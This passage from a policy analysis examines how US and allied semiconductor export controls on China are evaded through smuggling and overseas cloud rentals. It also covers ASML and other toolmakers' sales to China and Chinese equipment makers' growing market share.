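The threat to banks seems to have affected trade faster than years of diplomatic requests to the transit countries, although it made rerouting more expensive without ending it. Similarly, India's imports of Russian oil fell in 2025 after sanctions on two Russian companies, but not after the tariff. For chip policy, this suggests that pressure on the firms and banks that handle a sale would work better than a tariff on everything their country exports.

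AI chips should be easier to police than most of the goods Russia buys. Russian weapons use cheap, common components that thousands of distributors stock, whereas one company designs most of the chips China wants and can inspect its larger customers. Banks in Malaysia and Singapore also depend on dollars, so a threat of sanctions would worry them.

Other differences help the smugglers. The 30 servers Malaysia seized in October were worth about $400,000 each, so a few pallets can carry as much value as a much larger shipment of ordinary goods. China's economy is also far larger than Russia's, and Washington would hesitate to cut a major Chinese bank off from the dollar over a shipment of chips. Most importantly, a Chinese AI company can use chips that stay abroad, while Russia needs the components in its own factories.

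### Renting chips in other countries

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data for building AI models. They planned to train the models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the results back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the account. The smuggling estimates would not include this use, because no chips were smuggled. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted it unless the customer was under sanctions or had a prohibited purpose.

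An ally could therefore copy every American control on hardware and still host Chinese AI development. Chinese companies may rent more computing power than smugglers supply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and that about 9 million of them are available to rent. The 9 million is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and most of that capacity certainly goes to other customers. But if Chinese companies rented just over 7 percent of it, they would have as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

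A Chinese company that rents chips has to move large amounts of data, leave its work on somebody else's machines and accept that Washington may stop the arrangement, and it owns nothing when the contract ends. A smuggled chip avoids these problems once installed, but it comes without the manufacturer's support.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. It is the first serious attempt to limit this trade. Existing data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to comply, so early December is too soon to judge the effect. The rule may reduce rentals or move them to operators who check their customers less carefully.

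Enforcing export controls on cloud computing depends on what operators know about their customers. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rest on the assumption that a chip's users can be verified after its sale, but provide no way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips of each type a customer uses and for how long, so regulators could obtain much of the information without new technology. The records are less useful for identifying who owns a customer, and no single company's records cover all the work of a customer that uses several providers.

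ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs identity checks on cloud customers just to know how China is using American chips, whether or not it wants to stop that use. Banks run similar checks on account holders. Requiring these checks would be a bigger change for Malaysia or Singapore than requiring an export permit, because officials would have to supervise companies that rent out computers as well as those that ship them. Local data centres would also lose some customers, which is a reason to expect slow enforcement unless Washington offers something in return.

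## Substitution: what sales figures and Chinese suppliers show

A Chinese AI company can rent chips abroad, but a chip factory needs its machines on site. If allied governments restrict those machines, the factory may have to do without them, or it may substitute Chinese tools or foreign tools free of American content. Equipment makers sell openly and publish their revenue, so the evidence on substitution is better than on smuggling.

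### Equipment makers' sales to China

Customers in China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1 percent in 2024, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. News reports often give 33 percent for 2025. TrendForce explains that this is China's share of machine sales alone, which excludes servicing and upgrades. China's share of machine sales was 41 percent in 2024, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*.

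| ASML | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion | €34–39 billion |
| China's share of total sales | 36.1% | 29.1% | About 20% |
| Sales to China (total × share) | €10.2 billion | €9.5 billion | €6.8–7.8 billion |

ASML's sales to China fell by only about 7 percent in 2025. Much of the drop in China's share of its sales came from higher sales elsewhere. The 2026 forecast implies a larger fall, but ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before, as in July 2025, when it expected China to provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue.

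Other toolmakers depend on China at least as much. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that five leading suppliers sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024. China provided 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36 percent of Applied Materials'. In 2025 the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. This was despite a 34 percent fall in direct shipments from the United States to China, probably because the companies also supply China from factories in Southeast Asia. These figures cover different companies in different years, so they cannot show whether Tokyo Electron gained the sales that American companies lost.

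### Buying before the rules took effect

China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The first Dutch rule took effect that quarter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) puts the gap between the American rules of October 2022 and the allied ones at 9 to 11 months. It supports tighter controls and argues that such delays let China stockpile.

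ASML instead says it "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and then worked through a backlog of their orders, as heise's *Lithography systems* reports. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, ruled out stockpiling because the machines were in chip factories, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. That only rules out machines sitting in storage, because a factory that fears a ban can install a machine in 2023 that it would otherwise have ordered in 2026.

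The backlog helps explain why ASML's sales to China stayed high in 2024, after the first Dutch rule had taken effect. A rush to beat a single deadline would have ended sooner, although Chinese buyers may also have expected further restrictions.

The purchases weakened later controls, whatever the motive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories. Some of them help make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A new sales ban would leave these machines running unless it also covered servicing.

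### What further controls could cost ASML

Estimates of ASML's possible losses from the MATCH Act range from about $1 billion to $9 billion a year. According to IO+, the lowest estimate, $1 billion to $1.5 billion, counts only servicing in China, and the highest counts everything ASML sells there. The servicing figure is roughly consistent with ASML's accounts. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €24.5 billion in machine sales, or €8.1 billion, which leaves about €1.4 billion of ASML's Chinese revenue for servicing and upgrades.

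Morningstar's estimate of €5 billion to €7 billion, before counting any sales redirected to other customers, falls in between. JPMorgan expected ASML's 2028 revenue to be 10 percent below its projection if the bill became law (Pascoe 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). Ten percent of ASML's 2025 sales is €3.3 billion. In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China and about a third of Chinese demand for less advanced equipment. The same article says ASML earns around half its revenue in China, but ASML's accounts contradict this.

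The estimates differ because they cover different products and years, and because some allow for replacement sales. While the AI boom lasts, ASML can probably sell more machines elsewhere. Taiwan's share of its sales rose from 15.4 to 25.5 percent in 2025. In a downturn it would have more trouble finding new buyers, and it cannot transfer a contract to repair a machine in Shanghai to a customer elsewhere. Under Chinese decrees adopted this year, foreign companies also risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

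### Chinese toolmakers by type of equipment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tracks each country's share of the world equipment market. The table combines CSET's 2025 analysis with its update, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Equipment | What it does | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share in 2025 |
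|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization | Flattens the wafer | +8 percentage points | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | Cuts patterns into the wafer and removes residue | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | Adds very thin layers of material | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Negligible | 0.2% |

The largest gain of 2025 was 2.8 points in ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in the wafer. Progress varies even within a category. In 2024 Chinese companies had 10 percent of the market for one common deposition method, but less than 1 percent for atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips require.

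Chinese toolmakers have a larger share of the Chinese market than of the world market. If China bought 40 percent of the world's chipmaking tools and Chinese companies sold only to Chinese factories, a world share of 10 percent would be 25 percent of the Chinese market. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) attributes a similar share, 23 percent of Chinese equipment spending in 2025, to domestic tools.

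*Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives a higher share, at 35 percent of tools installed, up from about 25 percent in 2024. This figure makes more sense as a share of the tools installed in 2025, although the Korean article treats it as a share of all the tools in Chinese factories. If the article were right and factories had expanded their stock by 20 percent in 2025, about 85 percent of the new tools would have had to be Chinese. If the figure covers only tools installed in 2025, Chinese tools cost a little over half as much as foreign ones on average, which is plausible because lithography machines are so expensive.

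Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry association told Yicai Global that dozens of similar firms were fighting price wars (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*).

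Chinese chip equipment makers have orders extending into 2027, but late component deliveries could delay sales (Li 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). The memory maker YMTC is aiming for 70 percent domestic tools, though it still depends on foreign tools for its advanced storage chips (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

### The gap in lithography

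In 2024, China's best-known lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had about 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, which use a longer wavelength than DUV machines and print older, simpler chips. SMEE has also developed an immersion DUV machine, the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware wrote in spring 2026 that nobody had confirmed its use in production. About ten Chinese companies are now developing lithography machines.

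This leaves no firm basis for predicting when China will make immersion machines in volume. A prototype that prints a few wafers is only a first step, because a chip factory needs a machine that aligns dozens of layers accurately and runs day and night with few breakdowns. The manufacturer also has to be able to build many of them. An article in American Affairs describes a plan to develop production lines largely free of Western tools, starting with 40-nanometre chips and eventually reaching 7 nanometres. The plan would use foreign DUV machines in the meantime, so it depends on ASML's equipment.

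Critics of a servicing ban warn that it could encourage Chinese engineers to take ASML's machines apart and copy them. Doing so might help the engineers reproduce some components, but the optics, which ASML itself has to buy from Zeiss, would be difficult to copy.

### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The best statistical evidence on what export controls cost companies comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) started with 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions on American control lists. They used a database of business relationships to find the American suppliers of these institutions, then compared those suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and period.

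When Washington added a customer to its export control list, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined, and banks tightened lending to them.

The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries over the next three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, suggests that the suppliers had become more aware of political risk and feared that other Chinese buyers would pass goods on.

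The Chinese companies adapted more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted those sales.

These results are strong evidence that controls by the United States alone lead to backfilling. They are weaker evidence about what happens once allies join in, because the sample ends at about the time of the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023. The sample also covers many technologies besides chips. The $130 billion is a fall in share values, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales.

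A similar study of Dutch and Japanese suppliers would help show whether aligned controls hurt them as much. ASML's results suggest that strong demand elsewhere can protect a dominant company, but it may not protect a smaller Japanese toolmaker with several competitors.

### Removing American parts

Reinsch (2024) argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls encourage Chinese buyers to switch to Chinese tools or to suppliers in third countries. The next step for an allied toolmaker would be to redesign its machines without American parts, as some foreign companies did when they moved away from American suppliers in the 1980s.

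There is little public evidence that toolmakers such as ASML or Tokyo Electron have redesigned their products to avoid the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Under the current rules they would gain little from doing so, because the Dutch and Japanese governments already license most of their exports. A redesign might not work anyway, since a single chip can be enough for the FDPR to apply.

ASML would also struggle to replace its American light sources. The company says in its annual report that using several suppliers for a component is often uneconomic, especially for EUV machines. If Washington took over licensing from allied governments, toolmakers would have more reason to try to rely less on the United States. They might start by replacing ordinary components and their American staff, whom the rules also restrict.

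### Delaying China or building a rival

Supporters of controls argue that China would have developed its own tools anyway, and that controls buy time. CSET traces the effort to well before 2022 and notes that it accelerated about a decade ago, after the Made in China 2025 plan. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. It calculates that, adjusted for quality, this is less than 1 percent of the output of American-designed chips.

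Opponents reply that export controls could make Chinese factories buy inferior tools when government plans could not. Another American Affairs article says that Chinese companies in competitive industries prefer the best technology, wherever it comes from. A factory that loses access to foreign tools has to work with a local supplier, which gains revenue and experience. Dassen said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML would lose sales under the Act, but CSET, which has no such interest, also concluded that controls had accelerated China's effort.

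The opponents' other claim, that lost revenue will weaken allied companies' research, has less support so far. ASML's *Financial performance* shows that the company's research spending rose 9.2 percent to €4.7 billion in 2025, while its sales to China fell.

Controls can both delay China and help its toolmakers. Suppose China would master immersion lithography in 2035 without further controls, but in 2032 if a complete cut-off began in 2027. The cut-off would speed up Chinese development by three years, but it would also leave China without new machines for five years. The machines it already owns would reduce the shortage. After 2032, the allies could no longer restrict the supply.

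Aligned controls hurt Chinese factories more than US controls alone, but they also help Chinese toolmakers more. When only the United States restricts a tool, Chinese factories can buy a Dutch or Japanese one, so they lose little and have less need for a Chinese supplier. When every foreign supplier withdraws, the factories face a worse shortage and Chinese toolmakers have the market to themselves. Alignment is therefore most useful where China is furthest behind, as in lithography, and riskier in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already have working products.

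Better data could show how much of China's progress comes from the controls:

| What to measure | Result if Chinese policy is the main cause | Result if controls are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment that nobody restricts | Rises about as fast as for restricted equipment | Rises much more slowly |
| What Chinese factories buy when they can legally choose a foreign tool | Increasingly Chinese tools | Mostly foreign tools |
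| Growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales after a new control | Continues at the earlier rate | Speeds up for the affected tools |

In the 2025 figures, Chinese companies gained world market share in chipmaking tools and lost it in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging equipment. American and allied controls concentrate on chipmaking tools, which fits the view that the controls help Chinese toolmakers. But Beijing's chip fund also favours these tools, and a worldwide equipment shortage has pushed Chinese factories towards local suppliers. Separating these causes would require annual sales figures within China for each type of tool, and CSET's data do not record where companies sell their equipment.
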